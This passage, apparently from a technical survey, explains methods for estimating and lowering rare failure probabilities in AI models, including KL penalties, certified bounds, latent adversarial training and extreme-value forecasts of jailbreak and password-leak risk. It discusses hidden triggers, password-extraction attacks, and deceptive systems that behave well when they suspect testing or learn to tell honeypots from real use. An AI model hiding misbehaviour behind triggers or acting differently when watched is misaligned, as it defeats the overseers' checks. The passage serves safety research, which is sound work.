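Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The cautious imitator considers a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

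If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A KL limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the people, so an action they would never take remains impossible. The guarantee is weaker for actions that people rarely take. If they make a mistake once in a billion decisions, a divergence of 0.1 nats still allows it to happen 0.7% of the time. Nobody has an efficient version of this imitator for language models.

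*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar idea with several existing models and no KL penalty. It assumes that at least s of the k models are safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Find the s models that give this answer the lowest probabilities, and average those probabilities.
3. Divide by the average over all k models, and return the answer with the resulting probability.
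4. Otherwise start again, and give no answer after R attempts.

If two of three models are safe, the system never outputs an answer that only the unsafe model would give. In general, the system fails with probability at most R times the average failure probability of the s safest models. If these fail with probability 10^-9 and R is 10, the system fails with probability at most 10^-8. Unlike a KL limit, this bound keeps small probabilities small. But the method requires several models whose failures differ, and it relies on a correct assumption that s of them are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the method often gives no answer, and that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can make it much less secure.

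### KL penalties in practice

Recent experiments show that KL penalties can be useful without being reliable safeguards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model. The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, even though the language model ended up far from the original. This suggests that distance from a trusted model matters less than whether the reward remains accurate. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training could easily collapse without a penalty. A weight of just 0.0001 prevented this, but a weight that small offers almost no protection against rare failures.

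Stronger penalties can prevent a model from learning what its developer wants. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) examines models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow harmful task. A KL penalty suppressed this effect but also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from what they already did. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of answers that exploited the reward. Adding a strong penalty cancelled this reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model close to the original model, which exploited the reward more often.

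Periodically replacing the trusted model with the latest trained model lets a model learn more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that this worked better than a fixed penalty or one that gradually weakened. However, each replacement also allows the probability of a rare failure to rise further. A first stage with a limit of 0.1 nats can raise a failure probability from 10^-9 to 0.7%, and a second stage with the same limit, measured from the new model, can raise it to about 7%.

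A KL penalty can also make it harder to reduce the probability of failure, because removing bad outputs moves the model away from the trusted one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that once training is close to the best possible penalised reward, making bad outputs even less likely must lower that reward.

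## Penalising an estimate of the failure probability

A KL penalty or a penalty on large parameters can fall while p stays the same, because neither measures failure. A more direct approach is to estimate p during training and penalise the estimate. If q is the estimate, training minimises

total loss = task loss + λq,

where the task loss measures how well the model does its ordinary job. Training lowers this total by gradient descent, which calculates how the total responds to a small change in each parameter and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The penalty therefore has an effect only if q responds to small changes in the parameters, and this depends on how the developer calculates q.

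### Why plain sampling rarely helps

The simplest estimate q is the share of failures among randomly drawn inputs. If the failure probability p is 10^-9, a batch of a million inputs contains 0.001 failures on average, so q is 0 in about 999 batches out of 1,000. In the remaining batch, q is 10^-6, which is a thousand times too high.

Even a batch with a failure may give no gradient. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, explains why for deterministic models. A small enough change in the parameters changes none of the model's answers on a fixed sample, because a random sample almost never contains an input exactly on the boundary between right and wrong answers. The number of mistakes therefore stays the same, and its gradient is zero. The true error rate usually does change, because some possible inputs lie close to that boundary.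 To get a useful gradient from a sample, developers usually train on a smoother quantity, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

A chat model that picks its words partly at random does have a usable gradient. Write M(y|x) for the probability that the model gives output y on input x. The gradient of p is then

the average of C(y) × gradient of ln M(y|x),

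taken over random inputs and the model's own outputs. Each failure in the sample shows training which changes would make that output less likely. Harmless outputs have C(y) = 0 and contribute nothing, so a batch without failures again has no effect.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

With importance sampling, the developer draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, so q is usually positive. Lowering q then means finding failures and training the model not to repeat them, which Wu and Hilton point out is essentially adversarial training.

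In adversarial training, however, a developer can give each discovered failure as much weight as an ordinary example, whereas a failure with probability 10^-9 contributes only λ × 10^-9 to λq. Penalising ln q instead of q removes most of this difference. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p. For a model with random outputs, this is the average gradient of ln M(y|x) over failures, weighted by how often each would occur. Its size does not shrink as p does, so training on failures in realistic proportions lowers ln p.

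A search seldom finds failures in realistic proportions. Out of a million prompts, the medical chatbot from the importance sampling example fails on ten about drug doses and 90 others. If the developer searches only the dose prompts and training fixes all ten failures, q falls to 0, but p falls only from 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-5. Wu and Hilton cite earlier work in which training against one search method generally gave weak protection against other methods.

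The Alignment Research Center describes several ways a system can still fail after adversarial training. Users may try inputs that the developer's search didn't cover, and attackers may search with more resources than the developer had. A capable system may also deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training. To catch such a system, a developer can build honeypots, which are realistic but fake opportunities to cause harm, and train the model on any that it tries to exploit. Wu warns that this may only teach the model to distinguish fake opportunities from real ones. The failure probability would then fall on honeypots but stay the same in deployment.

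### Lowering the estimate before any failure has occurred

Activation extrapolation doesn't need a failing input, so Wu and Hilton suggest it could offer new ways to make rare failures rarer. They did not try training a model on its estimates. One of their methods would need a change before it could be used this way, because it counts the artificial samples that produce the target, and that count has zero gradient for the same reason a count of mistakes does.

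A Gaussian fit avoids this problem. Suppose a system fails when its risk score exceeds a threshold, and the developer fits a normal distribution to its scores on ordinary inputs. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the distance to the threshold in standard deviations is

z = (threshold - μ)/σ,

and q is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For z = 6, q is about 10^-9.

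Ten thousand inputs are enough to estimate μ to within about 0.01σ and σ to within about 0.7%. The scores vary smoothly with the parameters, so q has a gradient even though none of the inputs failed. Training can lower q by moving the mean away from the threshold or by reducing the spread of the scores. Reducing σ by 1% lowers q by about 31%, and reducing it by 20% lowers q by a factor of about 30,000.

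Now suppose the system also has a separate trigger, perhaps a particular phrase, that occurs in one input in a hundred million and always causes a failure. The fit misses this trigger. If the normal distribution is otherwise correct, training has the following effect.

| Change in σ | Distance to threshold (z) | Estimate (q) | True p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 10% smaller | 6.7 | 1.3 × 10^-11 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
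| 20% smaller | 7.5 | 3 × 10^-14 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |

For ten billion uses, the estimate falls from ten expected failures to 0.0003, while the true number falls only from about 110 to 100.

Collecting enough data to include the trigger would hardly help. Suppose the trigger raises the score to just above the threshold. Even if the developer could calculate μ and σ over the whole distribution, removing the trigger would lower q by only about 0.0007%, compared with the 31% from making ordinary scores 1% less spread out. The penalty would therefore barely favour removing it.

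Estimates that multiply probabilities can mislead training in the same way. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. Suppose each way depends on an internal feature that is active on 1% of inputs. Treating the features as independent gives an estimate of 10^-40 for the probability that all 20 are active at once. The features are common enough to measure, so a developer could train the model to make each half as frequent, which would reduce the estimate by a factor of about a million. But if the 20 features always appear together, the true probability would fall only from 1% to 0.5%.

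### Sound upper bounds as penalties

A sound upper bound U is never below p. If training lowers U to 10^-9, then p is at most 10^-9, no matter how training lowered U. If a developer penalises λU instead of λq, p therefore can't stay high while the penalty falls to a safe level.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to calculate such a bound for a neural network. Researchers call training with bounds of this kind "certified training".

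1. Choose a box of inputs by setting a lowest and highest value for each number in the input.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer could have. For a neuron's highest value, use the highest input where the weight is positive and the lowest input where it is negative.
3. Apply the neuron's activation function to both ends of the range. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, turns the range from -2 to 3 into the range from 0 to 3.
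4. Repeat this for every layer to get a range for the risk score.

If the highest possible score is below the failure threshold, no input in the box causes a failure, so p is at most the probability that an input falls outside the box.

Suppose the input consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers, and the box contains every input whose numbers all lie between -7 and 7. An input falls outside this box with probability about 2.6 × 10^-10, so if the box passes, p is at most that probability. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, whereas random testing would need about 12 billion inputs without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence. If the box doesn't pass, the highest possible score still has a gradient, so training can lower it until the box passes.

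Interval bound propagation often gives ranges that are much too wide, because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose x lies between -1 and 1, two neurons each calculate wx, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from -2w to 2w. Training can fix this by reducing w to 0, which makes the range exact without changing the result.

Tightening the bound can also make a model less useful. Suppose the score is w times the sum of the 100 inputs. Its standard deviation is 10w, but its highest value in the box is 700w, reached only when every input is 7. The box therefore passes only if the threshold is more than 70 standard deviations above the mean, although six are enough for a p of about 10^-9. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, training has to make w about 12 times smaller. If the model also uses this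 weighted sum for its task, the sum will respond only about a twelfth as much to the input. Newhouse and colleagues found that their language model became much less useful in this way when they put a small proven limit on its sensitivity.

### Choosing a system that is easy to bound

The hardness results concern testing arbitrary systems, including networks built from logical formulas. A developer who controls the training needs only one useful network with a small U, so their method doesn't have to work for every network. The penalty λU steers training towards such networks.

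This doesn't help if the hard calculation is part of the task. Suppose a useful model must act exactly when a certain complicated formula is true. Every model that does this perfectly acts on the same share of inputs. A fast procedure that always produced such a model and a tight bound on how often it acts would also quickly solve the formula problem behind the hardness results. So the developer has to accept a loose bound, a slow calculation or a model that does the task less well.

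Certified training also usually covers much less than the box in the example. Developers often certify a small box around each training input, which protects against slight changes to those inputs but guarantees little about the rest of D. Certifying small boxes around n random inputs doesn't by itself improve on the rule of three, because the developer still knows about other inputs only through the sample. To support a bound of 10^-9, the certified boxes must together contain all but a billionth of D's probability. For a language model, these boxes would also contain many internal values that no real prompt produces, and the model would have to behave safely on all of them.

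### Training on a calculated accuracy

Wu tested whether calculated estimates can work as a training objective, though at error rates far higher than those of rare failures. His recurrent networks read a list of n normally distributed numbers one at a time and had to give the position of the second largest. They had fewer than 100 parameters, too few to always be right.

For lists of three numbers, he could calculate the accuracy exactly. The network's ReLUs divide the inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function. In each region, the inputs that the network gets right satisfy a set of linear inequalities. On a sphere, the directions that satisfy these inequalities form a polygon, and a classical formula gives the polygon's area from its angles.

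He first trained each network in the usual way, on the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and then continued training on the exact accuracy. With three hidden neurons, this raised the accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. When he instead continued training the same network on a smoothed count of mistakes on random samples, the accuracy rose by only 0.93 percentage points. Training on the exact accuracy was unstable, and after about 300 steps the accuracy quickly dropped to 83.1% before slowly recovering.

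An exact objective also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds a good network. Training a network with two hidden neurons on its exact accuracy raised that accuracy only from 42.52% to 42.58%. The network often gave every answer the same score, which Wu counted as partly correct. When he changed the objective to count ties as mistakes, the trained network reached 46.2% accuracy under either definition.

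The exact method doesn't work for longer lists, so he developed an approximation. It describes the inputs in each region by a normal distribution, splits the region at each ReLU, and keeps only the 10,000 most probable pieces. He tried this on 16 networks with lists of four to eight numbers. Training on the approximation improved accuracy in 11 of them, with changes from −3.07 to +3.34 percentage points. Training on the smoothed count of sampled mistakes improved 14 and beat the approximation in 13, so sampling was usually the better training signal for common mistakes.

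An estimate can be inaccurate and still be useful in training, which is the most encouraging result for penalties. On one network, the estimated accuracy was many percentage points too low, but the true accuracy rose along with it. This may not hold for rare failures, because the method gives every region a positive probability, even if no input can reach it. In one network that Wu analysed exactly, 97.7% of the regions were empty. Small errors in those regions matter little when the network is wrong 20% of the time, but they could be much larger than a failure probability of 10^-9.

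### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal values directly, so it can reach failures without finding the inputs that cause them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into a list of internal values, and the second part, g, turns those values into an output. Training then minimises the average of

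the highest loss of g(f(x) + δ) over all changes δ of size at most ε.

In practice, a gradient-based search finds a harmful change δ, and training teaches the model to behave well despite it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applied such changes to the fourth layer of the language model Llama 2 7B. For comparison, it also trained a version with changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens.

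Suppose a model misbehaves when an internal feature exceeds 5. Ordinary inputs give values between -1 and 1, and a secret password raises the value to 6. A search over inputs would have to guess the password. Latent adversarial training instead changes the feature itself, by up to ε. If ε = 5, it can raise the feature from 1 to 6 and train the misbehaviour away, but if ε = 3, it can only reach 4 and misses the misbehaviour. A larger ε exposes more hidden failures, but it also forces the model to ignore larger differences in its internal values, some of which carry information it needs.

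This may be one reason for the reported drawbacks of latent adversarial training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that the method improves robustness but takes more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. It proposes training on statements about personality traits instead of examples of specific harms, and claims similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples. During this training, a change to the model's internal values pushes it to agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to disagree anyway.

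Other recent work tries to reduce the compute that training needs or to target the training better. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids retraining all of the model's parameters and reports a better trade-off between robustness and compute. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes the embeddings and gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. This resembles the worst-case weighting of ordinary training examples, except that the search creates new difficult cases during training, so the dataset doesn't need to contain them.

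Robustness to attacks still differs from p. Latent adversarial training does not estimate how often real inputs cause a failure, and its search may miss the most harmful change even within the limit ε. Interval bound propagation could cover every change within that limit, but its ranges would probably be far too wide to be useful for a large language model.

### Objections to training on the estimate

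In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi says a developer can treat an estimate as the real probability of a catastrophe or merely as a number to reduce. In the second case, an attacker looks for input distributions on which the estimate is relatively high, and training then lowers it on those distributions. He thinks this use is promising and expects experiments with much simpler estimators to be fairly useful, but he is more doubtful about the Alignment Research Center's ambitious version.

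The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example of this procedure. The attacker chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over inputs to make the estimated failure probability as high as possible, and training then lowers the estimate for that distribution. If nobody can find a failing input, every list of inputs that people write will have a failure probability of 0, but the distribution can still include failing inputs.

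Matolcsi objects that realistic distributions are much harder to construct than this. The attacker would have to describe a complicated distribution whose samples all look like real inputs, and predict that the model might misbehave on it without being able to name any input that would cause the misbehaviour.

There are partial answers to this. The Alignment Research Center notes that any process that turns random numbers into test inputs already defines a distribution. If a developer uses an AI model to write attacks, one can try to estimate the chance that it will write a successful one, even if it never has. Wu suggests training a model to generate realistic data from random numbers and using the distribution of its outputs. A developer could also add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, but most of the inputs are unrealistic. These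 methods make it easier to define a distribution, but they don't ensure that realistic failures are common enough in it to affect training. The estimator must also analyse the generator, not only the model.

Matolcsi also worries that training will exploit errors in the estimate. In the earlier example of checks on three bits, training could lower the estimate just by adding more checks, because each one halves the estimate without changing p. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because gradient descent follows any change that lowers the total loss.

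The Alignment Research Center agrees that modelling a network one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed. This method loses information between layers and can give positive probability to combinations of values that no input produces. The Center hopes to model all the layers together. It also has reason to expect that rough estimates would expose deliberate harm, because even a very careful deceptive system will sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its failure probability on test inputs should be higher than that of a harmless system. This argument is stronger for detection than for training, because penalising those mistakes could make the system either harmless or better at recognising tests, as with honeypots.

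Some triggers may be practically impossible to include in a test distribution. Matolcsi returns to the model that fails when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. A generator that guesses random primes of the right size would pick one of the two factors with probability of about 10^-305. Even with a perfect estimate of such a small failure probability, the penalty's effect on training would be too small to distinguish from noise. Penalising the logarithm wouldn't solve this. If the model also failed in some other way with probability 10^-20, the trigger would account for only about 10^-285 of the failures that determine the gradient.

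According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center accepts this objection and believes that the worst cases need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but he knows of no proposal for one. The alternative is to rely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model's output looks good for the same internal reasons as its outputs did in training. Latent adversarial training might also remove some of these triggers. If the model multiplies the factors and stores the result of the check in a single internal feature, a search could switch that feature on without finding the factors. But if the model needs the factors to decrypt its harmful instructions, switching on one feature would not be enough.

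## Extrapolating from near-failures and training for accurate forecasts

Ordinary jailbreaks usually have near misses, prompts that almost work, but a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 may have none. A prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 is closer to working than one that it refuses a billion times in a row. A tester who can read the model's output probabilities can measure this difference without seeing any harmful answers. Jones and colleagues use near misses to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be.

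### Fitting a line to the highest scores

The forecast starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that this prompt produces the bad behaviour. Write r for this probability, to keep it apart from the overall failure probability p. The prompt's risk score is then

ψ = -ln(-ln r),

which rises with r. The method has four steps.

1. Score M test prompts and sort them from highest to lowest.
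2. Estimate the fraction of all prompts that score above the i-th highest as i/(M + 1).
3. Plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score for the ten highest prompts, and fit a straight line, ln(fraction) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then forecast to be Q(n) = -(ln n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To turn the forecast back into a probability, the tester calculates r = exp(-exp(-Q(n))).

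Suppose a tester scores 999 prompts and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest prompt has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the highest has 10^-4. The line then has a slope of about -5.68 and an intercept of about -19.5.

| How rare the prompt is | Score (ψ) | Elicitation probability (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | -2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | -2.22 | 0.0001 |
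| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | -1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | -1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | -1.00 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies ln r by two-thirds. Sampling one answer to each of the 999 test prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But if the trend holds, a deployment with a million prompts would produce about 1.3 harmful answers on average, and its worst prompt would elicit a harmful answer about one time in 15.

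The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many draws follows one of three families of distributions after rescaling. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the fraction of draws above a score is close to a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a language model's loss falls regularly as computation increases. Searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect the best result to improve in a similarly regular way. This is a plausible guess, and the case for the method is mainly empirical.

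### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. To limit computation, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They then used small test sets of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

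The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

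Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually quite good but sometimes very bad, and the tester can't tell which from the forecast alone.

The line's advantage over the normal distribution was larger for estimating what fraction of prompts have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 0.5, when such prompts are too rare to expect one in the test set. The line's estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the normal distribution's by a factor of about 4,500. A moderate error in estimating a rare prompt's score leads to a huge error in estimating how rare a given score is.

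A harmful answer can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also drew at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. When a deployment prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test prompt did, the forecast was correct 75% of the time. Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling to estimate the probabilities instead.

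The method also worked for behaviour that users do not deliberately provoke. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. But a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it acts.

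These experiments don't test forecasts at the scale of a real deployment. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would require scoring billions of prompts.

### Two assumptions

The forecast depends on the tail staying straight. The extrapolated line predicts scores that are too high if the real scores level off as inputs become rarer, perhaps because they have an upper limit, and too low if the real scores rise faster and faster. Ten points from a small test set provide little evidence about the shape of the tail at inputs a thousand times rarer.

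The test set must also include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a jailbreak that works 90% of the time. There is a 99% chance that none of the 999 test prompts uses it, in which case the forecast for a million prompts will still be 0.065. But about ten of the million deployment prompts would use it, producing about nine harmful answers. Schwarzer and Niekum's result on distributions that differ only in the tail shows that it isn't enough for test prompts to resemble deployment prompts overall.

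### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum turn these observations into a formula. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

forecast - actual score = noise + curvature - missing inputs,

plus a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail but not for all. They measure each term in units of the tail's local slope, which is how much the score rises when inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer.

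The noise arises because the tester assigns each score a fixed rarity, while the score's true rarity is random. The highest of 44 scores may be a one-in-20 score or a one-in-500 score, and the tester can't tell which from the data. In these units, the noise has the same distribution for every model, so training can't remove it. When the tester uses the ten highest of 44 scores to forecast for a deployment of 891 inputs, the noise is typically about 3.2 units. So even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is typically as far off as if the tester had misjudged the deployment's size by a factor of 25.

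On average, this noise makes the forecast somewhat too high. The tester can remove the bias by placing the points slightly differently, but most of the noise remains. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no method in a broad class using the same ten scores can get the typical error below about 2.3 units, or a factor of about ten in deployment size. More test inputs help if the tester also fits the line to more of the highest scores, but a longer stretch of the tail is more likely to be curved.

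Curvature and missing kinds of input depend on the model as well as on the inputs. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, but a missing kind of input can only make it too low, which is the dangerous error.

To test the forecast on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The two extremes were both Gemma models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, but the error did not rise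 or fall steadily with model size in either family.

This is a fairly harsh test, since 44 prompts is very few and the factors come from each model's worst deployment size. In a related analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts but nearly unbiased when made from 5,000.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

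A better forecasting method can correct for curvature, but if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecasting method fixed and change the model.

Their training works as follows.

1. Collect a large set of inputs that includes some of the rare, risky kind.
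2. Split it at random into a small "fit set", which stands in for the tests, and a large "deployment set".
3. Fit the line to the highest scores in the fit set, and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared differences, then split the inputs again and repeat.

With N inputs in the deployment set, the j-th highest score there shows what to expect in a deployment of about N/j inputs. The loss is

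Σ w_j × (forecast_j - actual score_j)²,

summed over the scores beyond the range of the fit set. The weights w_j make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. A regularisation term, which for language models is a KL penalty relative to the original model, keeps ordinary behaviour from changing too much.

The loss here is the gap between the forecast and the truth, so lowering only the forecast would increase the loss if the forecast was already too low. If training instead penalised an estimate of the failure probability, it could lower the estimate without changing the true probability.

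But training can also close the gap by making the model riskier on common inputs. If the forecast is too low, training can raise the scores in the fit set until the line is steep enough to reach the worst deployment scores. The model's failures are then easier to predict because they are more frequent. In one experiment that had no protection against this and used the same split throughout training, the squared forecast error on new inputs fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

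Schwarzer and Niekum add a mask to discourage this. During training, each score contributes to the update only if its contribution would lower that score. When the forecast is too low, the model can therefore learn to lower the worst deployment scores, but it isn't directly trained to raise the fit scores. Some scores can still rise, because all inputs share the same parameters and a change that lowers the score on one input can raise it on another.

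The random splits prevent the model from memorising which inputs belong to the fit set. With a fixed split, the model can do this and raise only those inputs' scores, which does not improve the forecast on new inputs. With random splits, each input is sometimes in the fit set and sometimes not, so training has to change the overall shape of the tail.

### The password game and the gridworld

In the password game, a language model's instructions contain a secret password and tell the model never to reveal it. Each prompt is an attempt to extract the password, and the risk score depends on the probability that the next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, which the researchers had optimised against the model, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B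 on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

The gridworld is a small maze-like environment where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding traps. The risk score is the agent's expected regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps, and the rest had none. The fit sets had 96 layouts and the deployment sets had 1,920.

The researchers compared their training with two simpler approaches. Direct risk minimisation trains the model to lower its risk scores or, in the gridworld, to maximise its return. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecast with a formula fitted to the training data. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became.

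| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimisation | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk minimisation and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error fell about eightfold. In the gridworld, forecast training was no better than direct return maximisation until the researchers added calibration. However, it reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct return maximisation.

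In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, the forecast's accuracy hardly matters to a developer, which limits how useful the result is. The practical advantage of forecast training in this experiment was that it did less damage to the models' ordinary answers. When the researchers gave the trained models 16 ordinary prompts, those with forecast training answered 14 to 16 normally, while those with direct risk minimisation answered between none and nine.

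However, the amount of change was hard to measure. Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. At the first token of this reasoning, forecast training had changed the model over a hundred times less than direct risk minimisation, as measured by KL divergence. At the first token of a reply without reasoning, where the researchers had measured the risk, the changes from the two methods differed by less than a factor of two.

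A first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the squared error only 1.44-fold. This model leaked the password so often that failures were no longer rare, and the original forecast was already fairly accurate. After the researchers wrote stricter instructions and generated new attacks, the reduction was at least 131-fold at all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Training against a score based on one token could have taught the model just to leak the password later in its reply. To check this, the researchers generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. Neither the version with forecast training nor the one with direct risk minimisation leaked it. By the rule of three, this puts their leak rate below about 0.04% if the replies are independent,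 which is reassuring but far from confirming a probability of 10^-40.

The trained models were also easier to forecast with five methods that training had not used, so the improvement was not specific to the line fit used in training. In the gridworld, training still worked when the researchers estimated each score from a few sample episodes instead of calculating it exactly. The squared error fell by a factor of 6.5 to 29.7, depending on the number of episodes.

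### Changing the model as little as possible

Some of the improvement comes from reducing the spread of the highest scores. On a straight tail, the size of the forecast error is proportional to this spread, so training can reduce the error without making the tail any straighter. The forecasts do become more accurate, but this requires a large change to the model.

The minimal-change variant replaces the mask with a rule that lets a score rise back towards its original value if training has lowered it, but penalises any rise above that value. It also adds a second constraint, which keeps the spread of the highest scores close to what it would be if the original tail were straightened. Training then has to reduce the error mostly by changing the tail's shape.

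This variant reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4 in the stricter password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. It improved the forecast for every new password and for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. In one of those sets, the typical error fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude.

These factors are much smaller than 60, but they may be better evidence that training can straighten a tail. Schwarzer and Niekum recalculated the improvement after rescaling the trained models' scores to undo any squeezing. For the minimal-change variant in the password game, the factor was 3.45, and a perfectly straight tail would have given only 4.67. For the original method in the same game, the factor fell from 185 to 0.2, so the rescaled forecast was worse than the one before training. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that other ways of rescaling would give other values.

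The WildChat result also matters because the original method failed on these prompts. The first training runs reduced the forecast error at every model size but destroyed the models' ability to answer. Trained models of three sizes responded to ordinary prompts mostly with strings of asterisks. The KL penalty did not prevent this because it applied to the first token of the model's reasoning, while the damage was at the first token of the reply. Offensiveness is easy to forecast for a model that writes only asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. With the minimal-change variant and the penalty in the right place, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

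### What the training data must contain

The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. The deployment sets were also only about 8 to 20 times larger than the fit sets. A developer who tests a million prompts before a deployment of ten billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000.

Training also needs examples of the rare inputs. The fit sets in the password game usually lacked the strongest attacks, but the training data as a whole contained them, and the new passwords faced attacks of the same kind. In another experiment, the researchers drew the fit sets only from the mildest prompts and the deployment sets from the rest. This raised the squared error before training from 3.08 to 13.83, and training reduced it by a factor of 58.7, about as much as in the main experiment. But the training data was divided in the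 same way, so the model was trained on the same kind of difference it was tested on.

A developer who has never seen a certain kind of attack can't include it in the training data, and these experiments give no evidence that the forecast would account for it anyway. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets, for example one for each new group of tasks. The developer then has to collect and score a large set of inputs only once.

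### Predictable failures can still be frequent

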